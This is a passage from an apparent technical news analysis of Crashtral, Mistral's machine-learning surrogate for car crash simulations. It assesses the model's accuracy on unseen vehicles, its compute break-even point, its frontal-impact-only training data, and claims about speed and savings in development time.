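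However, the model failed on an unseen pickup when it had no new simulations to train on. Its average error was 106.2 millimetres, and fell to 16.9 only after further training on 100 simulations of that vehicle. Outside researchers found the same weakness in surrogates for aerodynamics. A carmaker would still need a solver at the start of each project to run these simulations.

Mistral used roughly 40,000 simulations as training data. If every simulation took the same amount of computing, saving 64 per vehicle would offset that only after about 620 new vehicles. Carmakers wouldn't have to run the training simulations themselves, though, because Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027. Production simulations also take far more computing than the public ones. If each took 12,000 processor hours, such as 24 hours on 500 cores, the saving would offset the computing used for the original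 data after about 11 vehicles.

#### Frontal impacts at one speed

All the training crashes are frontal impacts against a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h. Crashtral accepts impact speed as an input, but it can't have learned the effect of speed because the speed never changes in the training data. Faisal reports that side and rear impacts are planned for later versions and that Crashtral is not yet ready for production use. Stellantis is testing it on its own crash data.

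"In seconds" also slightly overstates the speed for the largest meshes. Razzaq reports that computing one moment of a crash takes 9 seconds on one processor for a mesh of 20 million points. A crash lasting a tenth of a second, shown every five milliseconds, has about 20 such moments and would take three minutes. That is still much faster than a solver run of up to 24 hours.

Brandstetter told Dotson that crash simulation takes up about 30% of the time between a car's first design and production, and that faster predictions could shorten development from three years to two. But 30% of three years is just under eleven months, so even eliminating crash simulation entirely would not save a full year. Mistral also expects engineers to keep running detailed simulations of the best designs, which makes a saving of several months more plausible.

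Brandstetter warned that using one model for many kinds of engineering may be difficult. Dotson adds that a model for vehicle collisions may not suit semiconductors or aircraft. Emmi AI had taken a similar position, intending each of its Large Engineering Models to cover many designs within a single field.
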